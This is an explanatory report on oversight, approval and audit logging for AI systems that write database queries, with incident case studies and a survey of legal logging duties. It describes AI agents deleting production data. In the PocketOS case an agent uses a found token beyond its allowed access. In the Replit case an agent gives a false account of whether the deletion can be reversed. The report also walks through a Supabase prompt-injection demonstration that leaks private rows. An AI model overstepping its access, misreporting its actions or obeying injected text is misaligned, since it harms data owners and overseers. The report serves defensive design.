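# Human approval and audit logging for database queries written by AI

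## What happens between a question and a database query, and where does oversight fit?

In an AI query system, a language model turns a request in ordinary language into a database query and has it run. Analysts and managers use such systems to get figures out of company databases without writing code. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Databricks Genie, Snowflake Cortex and BigQuery among the commercial platforms that already offer this. Some systems only answer questions, while others can also change data, and the database they change may be the one the business uses for its daily operations.

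An oversight layer consists of the software and people that check and record queries between the model and the database, and hold them where needed. Its designers have to decide what to record about each query and which queries should wait for a person's approval. Both decisions depend on the steps between question and answer, because information available at one step is often missing at the next.

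### Tables, rows and queries

A relational database keeps its data in tables. *Concepts*, a page in the PostgreSQL database manual, defines a table as a named collection of rows that all have the same named columns, with each column holding one type of data. A query is an instruction, usually written in the language SQL, to find or change rows.

Consider a retailer whose analysts use an AI assistant. The retailer, its staff and its figures are invented. Its table of customers has 2,000,000 rows, one for each customer, with columns for name, address, city and the date on which the customer last used the account. A second table, of returns, has one row for each order that a customer sent back. In October 2026 an analyst asks how many customers in Leeds returned an order last month. A correct query would be:

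```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT c.customer_id)
FROM customers c
JOIN returns r ON r.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE c.city = 'Leeds'
  AND r.returned_on >= '2026-09-01'
  AND r.returned_on < '2026-10-01';
```

SELECT marks the query as a read. JOIN matches each return to the customer who made it, WHERE keeps only the Leeds customers and the September returns, and COUNT(DISTINCT ...) counts each customer once. Without DISTINCT, the query would count a customer with three returns three times. The database would report no error, and the analyst would get a number that is too high.

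A read leaves the data as they were. INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE change the data: they add, alter and remove rows. CREATE, ALTER and DROP change the structure, meaning the tables and columns themselves, so that dropping the customer table removes the table and everything in it. Later the analyst asks the assistant to delete accounts unused since 2019, which she expects to be 212 rows. The model writes:

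```sql
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE last_used < '2019-01-01';
```

Her wording doesn't make clear whether a customer who last logged in during June 2019 counts. Omitting the second line is a greater danger, because the statement would still be valid SQL and would apply to all 2,000,000 customers.

### From question to answer

LangChain's *Build a Question/Answering system over SQL data*, a guide for programmers using the company's software framework, divides the path from question to answer into three steps: the model writes a query, the program runs it, and the model puts the result into words. Two more steps matter for oversight: retrieving table descriptions before the model writes anything, and making the policy decision before the query runs.

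Retrieval comes first because the model has no prior knowledge of the retailer's tables. *AGENTNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a JPMorganChase system that prepares a description of every table and column in advance. When a question arrives, the system adds all the descriptions to the prompt if they fit, and otherwise adds those closest to the question's key terms. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a survey of the field, reports how much this kind of context helped LinkedIn's internal system. When the model was given written descriptions, past queries and notes on business terms in addition to the bare table structure, the share of correct or nearly correct responses rose from about 9% to about 48%, and the rate of invented tables and columns fell from about 23% to about 1%.

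Retrieval can expose customer data. In LangChain's worked example, the tool that describes the invoice table also returns three sample rows, including billing addresses. A similar tool at the retailer would put three customers' names and addresses into the prompt before the model writes its SQL query, and a log that starts with that query would not record that exposure.

The model then writes the query, sometimes incorrectly. BIRD, a standard test, has 12,751 pairs of questions and queries over 95 databases. Dave and colleagues give 81.67% as the best published result on its test set, while Bogdanov and colleagues report 78.1% for their own system at JPMorganChase and cite 93% for human experts. These figures are only roughly comparable because the JPMorganChase result comes from a different part of the benchmark, and its scoring accepts answers that contain the right value along with others.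 That system also used GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken. Even at the best published score, nearly one query in five is wrong, and a wrong query can run without producing an error.

The next step is the policy decision, in which the oversight layer allows the query, refuses it or holds it for approval. At the retailer, a sensible rule would allow the Leeds count and hold the deletion. LangChain's simplest design has no such step, and the company's guide notes that the program will run a query for any input, even "hello". The guide describes execution as the most dangerous part of the chain and shows how to add a pause before it. The program saves its progress, stops, and continues from the same point once a person has approved the query.

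The database now runs the query under whatever login the software supplies. For the Leeds question it returns one row containing one number, say 1,284. For the deletion it normally returns no customer data, only the number of affected rows (those the query changed or deleted). The program passes the result to the model, which writes a sentence for the analyst. LangChain's version puts the question, the query and the full result into the prompt for that sentence, so the model receives every returned row. If an outside company hosts the model, those rows leave the retailer.

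These steps often repeat. When a query fails, the software can send the error message back to the model for another attempt. In one of LangChain's examples, the model is asked how many albums the band Alice in Chains has. It first queries a table called "albums", which does not exist, then lists the real tables and queries the right one. The JPMorganChase system allows up to four attempts in all and tests candidate queries by running them against the database. One request can thus produce several queries, and the analyst may know of only the last. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls it impractical to ask a user to approve every step of such a system, because the approval requests multiply with the number of questions, attempts and database calls.

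### Permission, approval and logging

Permissions determine what a login may do. In PostgreSQL, only a new table's owner and the administrators can normally use it until someone grants access to other logins. PostgreSQL's *Privileges* lists separate rights to SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and TRUNCATE, which empties a whole table at once. If the retailer gives its assistant a login with only the SELECT right on the customer table, the analyst's deletion fails however she phrases the request. For structural changes, Postgres Pro's *Privileges* explains that the right to modify or destroy an object comes with owning it, so an assistant that uses the owner's login can drop the customer table even though nobody granted it that right.

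Database permissions are coarse, though. The ordinary DELETE right on a table covers deleting 212 rows and deleting 2,000,000 rows alike. An administrator who wants to distinguish between these cases has to add further rules or involve a person.

Approval is a named person's decision to let one specified query run. A reviewer at the retailer can ask whether 212 is a plausible number, or whether some of the dormant accounts still hold store credit. Approval doesn't expand the login's rights, so an approved deletion still fails if the assistant's login lacks the DELETE right. Approval protects the data only as far as the reviewer understands the query.

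A log lets the retailer find out afterwards who asked for what. It does not prevent a deletion, and restoring the deleted rows requires a separate copy of them. Logging can also give early warning of an attack. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C recommends monitoring failed calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries before one works. A log of only successful queries would miss those tries. A system can also require logging before it runs a query. If it fails closed, it refuses the query when a check or the log is unavailable.

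The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) recommends several separate measures, including minimum permissions, human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, and continuous monitoring of AI agents' actions. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reproduces another item from the same list, on logging and auditing. If a retailer gave an AI a login with too many permissions, excellent logs could show how the customer table was lost but would not prevent the loss.

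### Four places for oversight

Designers can put these controls in the instructions to the model, in the application around it, in a gateway, or in the database. A gateway is a program that every query must pass through. It holds the database password instead of the model.

| Place | What is available there | What is missing there |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | The question, the conversation and the table descriptions | Any means of enforcing a rule |
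| Application | The question, the user's identity, the generated SQL and the answer | Queries that reach the database by another route |
| Gateway | Every query that passes through it, and the size of the result | The question and the user's name, unless the application sends them |
| Database | Queries from every route, and the number of rows they change | The question, the answer and, behind a shared login, the person |

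Instructions are the easiest of these to add and the weakest. LangChain's sample prompt includes an instruction not to make any statement that changes the database. This may reduce accidents, but David C points out that current models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. In an attack called prompt injection, a customer of the retailer could type a command into a delivery note, and the assistant might act on it after reading the note in a query result. David C advises relying more on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the whole system can do.

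The application can apply such a rule in ordinary code. The JPMorganChase system blocks nine kinds of statement, including insert, update, delete, drop and truncate, before they execute. The application is also the natural place to show a reviewer the question and the generated SQL side by side, because it already holds both. It is harder for the application to work out what a statement will do. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) describes a parser that extracts every table and column from the SQL, so the check does not depend on the model's own account of what it is reading. The test covered nine round trips on a sample database, and the paper leaves open how well the method handles views (saved queries that look like tables) and stored procedures (programs kept inside the database). This gap matters for the retailer because a SELECT statement in PostgreSQL can call a stored function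 that deletes rows, without the word DELETE appearing in the query.

An application check also fails if another program has the same password and connects directly to the database. A gateway addresses this by withholding the password from the programs that send queries through it. *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (2026), a design for moving data between database products, similarly keeps credentials out of the prompt and allows the tool that inspects table structure to be read-only. *Data Facts* (2026) describes a design with a gateway in front of each database. The gateway checks the requester's identity and rights, then records who made the request, under which right, what the action was, whether it succeeded and how many results came back. This record does not include the user's original question, so if the retailer's gateway kept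 only these items, an investigator could establish that the assistant had deleted customers but not what the analyst had asked for.

*FactGate* (2026) describes a stricter prototype. Its gateway translates the model's SQL into a plan built from operations that the organisation has declared in advance, and refuses whatever it cannot translate, so the model's own text never runs. This makes the system less flexible, because it cannot answer questions outside the declared operations. The design also does not cover attempts to bypass the gateway and reach the database directly. With any gateway, the retailer has to configure the database so that the assistant and its tools can connect only through the gateway.

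The database therefore has to enforce permissions. It applies its rules to each login however the query arrives, and only it can count the rows a deletion actually removes. But it has much less information about people. If the assistant connects through a service account, a login used by software and often shared by many people, the database's log shows the same name for the analyst as for everyone else in the company. Wang and colleagues warn that such an account may also have broader rights than the person asking, who could then obtain data she has no right to see. After a bad deletion at the retailer, the application's log could identify the analyst and her request, and the database's log could show how many rows were lost. An investigator needs an identifier shared by both logs to connect the two records.

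## What has gone wrong when AI agents reached production data?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run commands or open files, without a person carrying out each step. Production data are the live data a business runs on. In July 2025 an AI agent deleted production data belonging to SaaStr, a community for people who work in business software, and in April 2026 another agent did the same to PocketOS, a small software company. In two other cases from 2025, Microsoft's Copilot left the names of some files out of an audit log, and security researchers showed that an assistant connected to a Supabase database could disclose private rows. Much of the public evidence comes from the customers and researchers involved, and some of it is text the agents produced, so the source of each claim matters.

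### Replit, July 2025: a freeze that existed only as an instruction

Replit is a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, spent nine days using it to build an application for his community. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the agent then deleted a production database with 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

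The agent could reach the live data because there was only one database. Lemkin's team had never thought that the preview and development versions of the application would share it. An agent with permission to alter the test database therefore also had permission to alter the live one, and the freeze was only a sentence in a conversation, so it did not remove that permission. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture that uses the case as an example, says the data was lost when the agent ran a command that applies a new table structure to the database. Such a command can delete rows even if no one asked for a deletion.

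Replit confirmed the deletion. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database", and he called this unacceptable. The number of records and the eleven warnings are Lemkin's claims. The agent itself generated the explanation that it "panicked" when its queries came back empty, and nobody can check that explanation.

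The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier state, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. The Stack quotes Replit documentation under which a rollback covers database changes, and Dhaka Stream reproduces a statement in which Masad said that Replit had backups and a one-click restore. According to TechTarget, Masad also said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. If so, the agent may have answered confidently without information about the feature, which would explain the false answer without any intent to deceive. It would not explain Lemkin's further claim that the agent tried to conceal the deletion, for which his account is the main evidence. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, still refers to permanent data loss, even though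 Lemkin recovered the data.

According to the Texas lecture, the agent's own account is the only record of what happened that day. Replit may have had server logs that it never published, but Lemkin was working from a chat window. A query log would not have prevented the deletion, but it would have given him the exact command, the time and the number of affected rows, so he could have started the recovery knowing what the agent had done.

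Human approval could have enforced the freeze. Review is unusually easy during a freeze because every change is wrong, so Lemkin could have refused the command without understanding it. Removing the agent's write access would have been simpler still, since it needs no reviewer. Replit chose to separate the development and production databases and confine the agent to the development one by default. According to Replit's current documentation, each published application has its own production database. The company also announced a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. SaaStr welcomed both changes but noted that neither truly enforces a freeze.

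### PocketOS, April 2026: a deletion without SQL

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 when the AI agent deleted the company's production data. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and AI Incident Database's *Railway API* both date the deletion to 24 April 2026. Crane's own post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, is dated 25 April and says the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon".

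The agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when a login problem stopped it. By Crane's account, it looked for a workaround and found an API token in an unrelated file. An API token lets a program use another company's service. The agent used this one to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. In nine seconds, the command deleted the storage volume that held the live database's files.

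The incident involved no SQL, so a gateway in front of the database would have logged only that the database stopped responding. Database permissions would not have helped either, because a login limited to SELECT can't stop someone from removing the storage underneath. The retailer with the two million customers could give its assistant a read-only login, route every query through a gateway, and still lose the customer table if the assistant can open a file that contains a hosting token.

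Railway gave its account in a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane's statements come from his own post, as quoted by Live Science and The Daily WTF.

| Point | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | PocketOS created it to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete volumes | It carried access to the whole account; narrower tokens existed, but the choice was not obvious to users |
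| Confirmation | Railway's system asked for none | The API deleted at once, while the same action in the dashboard had a 48-hour delay |
| Backups | They sat in the same volume and disappeared with it | They only looked unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway keeps further copies elsewhere |

The two sides agree on the most important causes: the token was too powerful, and the API carried out an irreversible command immediately. On the backups, the outcome favours Railway. Tom's Hardware reproduces a post of 27 April in which Crane confirms that Railway had recovered the data. That post contradicts Techzine's description of the loss of several months' data as lasting. Before the recovery, some rental companies could not find the bookings of people who had come to collect a car, and PocketOS was piecing reservations together from payment records, calendars and emails.

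The surviving evidence includes the request itself, which Abdelwahab prints with the token removed and which is good evidence of what happened. He adds that Railway's API treated it exactly like a request from an ordinary deployment script, so a log that identified callers only by token would have pointed to PocketOS's account and not to an agent. The agent's "confession" also survives. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken every rule it had. Live Science cautions that such systems generate text from patterns in their training and the current conversation, and that agents can tailor their replies to please the user. An angry question is likely to draw an apology whatever the true cause was, so the confession is weak evidence of why the incident happened.

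Crane had written safety rules into the project's configuration, but they did not prevent the deletion. A confirmation step at Railway might have, if it had asked a person rather than the agent. Somebody repairing a login in a test environment would have had good reason to refuse a request to delete a production volume. Railway instead extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. Unlike approval, a delay does not require anyone to judge the command correctly in advance, but somebody has to notice the mistake within two days. A token limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion.

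### Microsoft 365 Copilot, August 2025: a log with missing names

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from a company's own documents and emails. Each answer should leave an audit record, which, according to Microsoft's documentation, shows who used Copilot, when and where, and which files or other resources it opened to produce the answer. Copilot can open only what the signed-in user may open, so the failure here was in the audit log rather than in permissions.

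Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed the fault on 4 July 2025, while testing a product that relied on the audit log. Copilot had summarised a file, but the log did not show this. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he reports that he could cause this at will by asking for the summary in a certain way, and that it also happened by chance. Korman calls the resulting log empty. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) gives a more exact account, in which Copilot did generate an audit event but the event lacked the file's name. Such a gap is harder to notice than a missing event because the number of events looks normal, and only someone searching for everyone who opened a particular document gets a wrong answer.

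Microsoft's position is known mainly from the replies Korman quotes. The company rated the flaw "important", one step below its top rating, and told him a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It declined to issue a CVE, the public catalogue number security staff use to track a flaw, because customers didn't need to do anything. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform them. heise online's *AI assistant* adds that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had described the logging problem at a security conference in August 2024, a year before the repair. Office 365 for IT Pros then tested the repaired system with the kind of request that had caused the problem and found the files in the record.

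Korman reports no theft that exploited the gap in the log, but the gap can still hamper an investigation. If a company suspects that a departing employee read confidential files through Copilot in the spring of 2025, it can no longer clear the employee just because the log doesn't list those files. The later fix cannot recover file names that Copilot didn't record at the time.

Approval would have made no difference, because nobody would hold for review an employee's request to summarise a document she is allowed to read. Testing the log would have helped, by opening a known file through the assistant and checking that the log entry named it. The retailer could run the same test by asking its assistant about one known customer and looking for the query in the log.

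A related case suggests that one successful test of logging is not enough. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) compared Microsoft's list of logged events with those that appeared in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building agents. The researchers changed an agent's settings, waited 24 hours, and found that four documented kinds of event had left no entry, including switching off the logging of the agent's conversations. Microsoft repaired all four by October 2025. When Datadog tested again the following month, two were missing. Both were still unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft's engineers reported that they could not reproduce the problem.

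### Supabase, 2025: private rows disclosed in a demonstration

Supabase provides databases to software developers and publishes an MCP server, a program that gives an AI assistant tools, in this case for querying a Supabase database. In mid-2025 the security firm General Analysis demonstrated how an attacker could make such an assistant leak its user's data. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises the scenario. A developer asks the assistant for the latest support tickets. An attacker can submit a ticket, as any customer can, containing text that leads the assistant to read a private table and copy the contents to a place where the attacker can see them. This is prompt injection, as in the example of the retailer's delivery note, but here it exposes private data.

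Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, attributes the danger to combining access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out, which the Supabase tools provided together.

The assistant could reach the private table because, as General Analysis noted, its login was exempt from row-level security, rules that a PostgreSQL database can apply to limit which rows a login may see. Supabase's reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025), says that the rules "remain fully enforced" but acknowledges that the server ran with higher privilege in the demonstration. The two accounts are consistent, because the database enforced the rules on every login subject to them and the assistant's was exempt. An outsider with no database access could therefore use a developer's access.

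Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak through these tools. The demonstration does not contradict this, because General Analysis built the target itself. Supabase acknowledged, however, that its safeguards reduced the risk but did not remove it. It had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to obey commands in the results, tested the warnings on weaker models that fall for such tricks more easily, and experimented with a second model to spot dangerous text.

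A read-only login would have stopped the demonstrated attack, which ended with a write to the database. Willison accepts this but still describes the remaining risk as enormous, and Supabase names prompt injection as its main concern even in read-only mode. The assistant can still read the private table, and once the rows are in its prompt, they can leak through any other channel the assistant has, such as an email tool.

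A log of the SQL alone would have contained two valid statements from a developer's session, a read and an insert. To find out why they ran, an investigator would also need the ticket that the model had read just before. That ticket, returned by an earlier, harmless query, contained the evidence of the attack.

Approval had a fair chance of working here, because the developer had asked for support tickets and a query on an unrelated private table would have looked out of place. Supabase recommends that users keep manual approval switched on for every action, but warns that they will tire of it and that part of a query may be off screen. Its firmest advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, and to use test databases or anonymised copies instead. That suits a developer building an application better than it suits the retailer, whose analyst needs to count the real September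 returns. An anonymised copy would serve her only if somebody kept it up to date.

### Instructions, confessions and reads

Lemkin's instructions in capital letters and Crane's configuration were both written limits for a model, and both failed. Supabase added similar written warnings to query results, but does not consider them sufficient. These cases can't establish how often models obey such instructions, because people publicise failures. Models may nearly always obey, but a single lapse can delete a company's records. A separate database, a narrower token or a login without write access would have limited the damage whatever text the model produced.

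The agents' statements about themselves were unreliable in both deletions. Replit's agent was wrong about a fact that Lemkin could test, and he told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. The PocketOS agent blamed itself, but nobody could verify its account. An oversight layer should therefore build the query record from the software that passes on and runs the query. If it also stores the model's explanation, it should mark it as something the model produced. The Texas lecture likewise teaches students to record each effect and verify it against the actual state of the system.

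Deletions attract the most attention, but both deleted databases were recovered, whereas disclosure can't be undone. If the retailer loses its customer table, it can restore the previous day's copy, but it can't recall two million leaked names and addresses. A rule that held only INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE statements for approval would have let the Supabase assistant read the private table and, at best, stopped it one step before the attacker saw the contents. The rule would not have applied to a Copilot user reading files without leaving a record.

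## What do laws and standards already require to be recorded?

For some kinds of data, existing rules require a record of every read. Which rules apply to an AI query system depends mainly on who operates it and whose data it reaches. US federal agencies, shops that store card numbers, hospitals and police forces all follow different rules, most of which were written with human users and conventional software in mind.

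The retailer's ordinary customer data falls under the UK GDPR, the country's general data protection law. It requires the retailer to keep personal data secure and to be able to show that it complies, but doesn't specify which fields to log. A company in that position usually takes its list of fields from a published standard.

### The general catalogue: NIST SP 800-53

The broadest such standard is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually known as SP 800-53, from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is a catalogue of safeguards, called controls. US federal agencies must choose controls from it, and many companies follow it voluntarily.

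Control AU-3 covers the content of audit records. Each record has to establish six things:

- what type of event occurred
- when it occurred
- where it occurred
- its source
- its outcome
- the identity of any people, processes or objects associated with it

Suppose the retailer's assistant runs the deletion without its WHERE line and empties the customer table. A log entry could record the event type (DELETE), the time, the database name, the application server's address, the outcome ("success"), the assistant's service account and the table name. That entry arguably covers all six items in AU-3, because NIST accepts "user or process identifiers" as identities. But it leaves out the analyst's name, her request and the fact that the WHERE line was missing. The number of deleted rows could be recorded under the outcome, which NIST says includes "event-specific results", but AU-3 doesn't mention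 row counts.

AU-3(1) lets an organisation add its own fields to audit records, and two optional fields that NIST suggests come closer to what an AI query needs. One is the individual identities of people behind a group account, which would put the analyst's name beside the service account. The other is the access rules that the system invoked. This is the closest the catalogue comes to recording the policy decision, although a list of rules may not show whether the oversight layer allowed the query, refused it or held it for human approval.

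AU-12(4) requires the ability to audit the parameters of queries on data about people. NIST defines these parameters as the explicit criteria that "an individual or automated system" submits to retrieve data. SQL written by a model fits that definition. For the Leeds question, the log would hold the city and the two dates, but not necessarily the rest of the query. If the model had left out DISTINCT and counted some customers three times, a log of parameters alone would be the same as for the correct query. The definition also covers only retrieval, not deletion.

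The catalogue's provision on human approval is AC-3(2), dual authorization, which requires two authorised people to approve an action before the system executes it. Each organisation decides which commands need this. If the retailer chose deletions from the customer table, two people would have to approve removing even 212 dormant accounts. NIST presents the control as a defence against insiders and suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion less likely. It also tells organisations to weigh the risk of waiting for two people when public safety or the environment needs an immediate response. A model that writes a wrong query is a different threat, and dual authorization gives less protection against it if both approvers misread the query.

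AC-3(2) is also easy to leave out. SP 800-53B, a companion document that sets default controls for federal systems, doesn't include it in any security baseline, though it includes AU-3 in all of them. NIST doesn't set a retention period either. Under AU-11, each organisation chooses its own, which must be long enough to support investigations and meet any other rules that apply to the organisation.

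### Payment cards: which reads count, and who may query

If the retailer stores card numbers, it has far less discretion over what it logs. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), now in version 4.0.1, applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data, and the card companies enforce it through contracts. Requirement 10 lists the events to log, including all individual user access to cardholder data, every action by someone with administrative access, and invalid access attempts. Each log entry must include the user, the type of event, the date and time, success or failure, the event's origin, and the name of the affected data, system component, resource or service.

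This resembles NIST's list, but the records must identify individual users, so a database log that names only a shared service account is not enough. The retailer would have to add the analyst's name from the application's log. Under Requirement 10, the retailer must also keep logs for at least twelve months, with the latest three months immediately available for analysis.

Requirement 7.2.6 limits who may query stored card data. Ordinary users may query it only through applications or other programmatic methods, and their access and permitted actions must be based on their role and limited to what they need. Only the responsible administrators may query the data directly.

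The standard's stated objective for 7.2.6 is to prohibit direct, unfiltered, "ad hoc" query access by anyone except an authorised administrator. An AI assistant is an application, so on a literal reading an analyst may use one. But conventional applications offer a fixed set of queries, such as looking up one order, whereas a model can write any query its user describes. An assistant that turned any sentence into SQL and ran it on the card table would therefore give the analyst much the same freedom as direct access. Limiting each role to certain tables and operations, as FactGate's gateway does with its declared operations, would fit the requirement better. The standard does not require a person to approve each query.

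### Health records: a duty to log without a list of fields

The Security Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers, and the contractors that handle patient data for them. Its audit-controls provision, section 164.312(b) of the federal regulations, requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information, but does not list which fields to record. A separate provision requires regular review of records such as audit logs and access reports.

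A hospital therefore has to decide for itself what counts as an adequate record of an AI query, and defend that decision if a regulator investigates. This flexibility lets it add the user's question or the model's version without waiting for a new rule, but also lets it log very little until something goes wrong.

As worded, HIPAA's six-year retention rule covers a hospital's logging policy and probably its written record of a log review. It does not plainly cover raw logs, although people often cite it for them. Section 164.316(b) requires an organisation to keep its written policies and procedures for six years, along with a written record of any "action, activity, or assessment" that the Security Rule requires it to document. The audit-controls provision requires a hospital to record activity in its systems, but does not describe each log entry as such documentation.

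Some organisations keep the logs for six years anyway, which can help them comply with HIPAA's Privacy Rule. The rule gives patients a right to a list of certain disclosures of their information over the previous six years. The list excludes disclosures for treatment, payment and ordinary healthcare operations, among others. If an AI query system sent patient data outside the hospital for a purpose that is not excluded, the hospital would have to account for the disclosure, and the log might be the only source of the information it needed.

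### Police data: must a log contain the reason?

The most detailed rules on logging reads apply to police records, and EU and UK law now differ on whether the log must include the reason for each read. Article 25 of the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive requires authorities to log the collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure of personal data. For consultation and disclosure, the log must make it possible to establish the justification, the date and time and, as far as possible, who consulted or disclosed the data and who received them.

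The UK copied these duties into section 62 of the Data Protection Act 2018, in the part headed *Law enforcement processing* (2018). They apply to police forces, other authorities that use personal data for law enforcement (such as prisons), and organisations that process data on their behalf, according to *Who must keep logs?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). A supplier running an AI query system for a police force would be in the last group.

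The six operations match SQL fairly well. INSERT corresponds to collection, UPDATE to alteration, DELETE to erasure and SELECT to consultation, while a JOIN may count as combination. ICO's *What is logging?* defines consultation as "accessing or analysing" information. If a police analyst asks an assistant how many people in Leeds have a caution for burglary, the answer is only a total, but the system has analysed personal records to produce it, so under that definition the force has to log the query. Section 62 requires the log to identify the user only "so far as possible". If the force's application already identifies the analyst who typed the question, the force would find it hard to argue that recording her name was impossible.

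For an erasure, the regulator considers it enough for the log to show what information an identified user erased and when, without preserving the information itself. Section 62 also allows a force to use its logs for only four purposes: verifying that processing was lawful, monitoring itself (including in disciplinary proceedings), protecting the data's integrity and security, and criminal proceedings. Training a better query assistant on past queries does not clearly fit any of these.

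Recording the justification proved difficult. Section 62 had a transitional exemption for systems set up before 6 May 2016 where compliance would take disproportionate effort, and in 2023 the government extended it by three years, to May 2026. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Data Protection Act 2018 (Transitional Provision) Regulations 2023* (2023) explains that some of the older products did not let officers enter a reason each time they opened a record, and the alternative was to write reasons on paper. Twelve EU member states had also postponed the logging duties for their older systems. The same memorandum says the government would try to abolish the justification requirement because it was the hardest item to automate and investigators rarely used it in misconduct cases.

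The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* removed the requirement for UK police to log their justification for consulting or disclosing personal data. Section 82 deletes the words "justification for, and" from the consultation and disclosure provisions in section 62 of the Data Protection Act 2018. The change took effect in August 2025, two months after the Act became law. The ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025) confirms that UK forces no longer need to log their reasons, but must still log who consulted or disclosed the data, when they did so, and who received the data. Police in EU countries must still log a justification under Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive.

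The government's *Data (Use and Access) Bill factsheet* argues that written reasons contribute little to accountability, that officers have to enter them by hand, and that dropping them would save up to 1.5 million hours of police time a year. That figure is an upper limit, and it comes from the government that was promoting the bill.

A false reason can still be useful evidence, even though the government is probably right that an officer who looks up a former partner will not type the true one. If the officer cites a burglary case, an investigator can check whether the former partner has any connection with it, and the officer cannot easily invent a different explanation later. Investigators rarely used the recorded reasons, but that may only be because officers recorded them badly, which would support better software as much as repeal.

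Recital 57 of the directive suggests that knowing who consulted the data might make it possible to establish why they did so. For example, a detective's searches can be compared with her assigned cases. This works less well for an analyst whose job covers the whole database.

An AI query system can save each request with little extra work for the user, who has to type it anyway. But the request may not include the reason for the search. An investigator who reads "Show me every address for this man since 2020" can see what the officer wanted, but not why. A police force may therefore still decide to ask for a case number when officers search for named people, even in the UK, where the law no longer requires a reason.

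### The EU AI Act: detailed duties for a narrow class

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be technically capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview from a German engineering and certification organisation, lists three purposes the logs must serve: detecting risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. For most high-risk systems, Article 12 lets the provider choose which fields to log.

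The EU AI Act sets specific logging requirements for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which might compare a face on camera with a database of suspects. The logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This comes closer than any of the older rules to a record of an AI-assisted search, because one log connects the input, the database and the human check.

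Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. It does not require anyone to approve every output before it takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This two-person rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

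Article 19 requires providers, who develop a system or have it developed, to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, who use the system professionally. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, or longer where the system's purpose makes that appropriate, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A company that builds a high-risk assistant for its own staff can be both provider and deployer.

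Most internal query assistants fall outside the Act's high-risk class because the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. A system can qualify as high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also qualify if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit scoring, policing, migration and justice. Neither counting returns in Leeds nor deleting dormant accounts is on that list. The deletion query could destroy two million records, but the ability to damage a database does not make a system high-risk.

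The retailer's assistant could become high-risk if managers used it to evaluate employees and decide on promotions, which would bring it under the employment heading. Article 6(3) exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as narrow procedural tasks, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Use by the human resources department can therefore create duties that don't apply when the sales department uses the same software.

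None of these duties applies yet. High-risk systems on the Annex III list were due to comply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028.

### ISO/IEC 24970: a standard for AI logs, still in draft

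Article 12 requires logs but does not specify their format, and two new standards are meant to help with that. The international one is ISO/IEC 24970. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry for it, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, gives its scope as common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use with a risk management system. The scope is not limited to high-risk systems, so the retailer could adopt the standard voluntarily.

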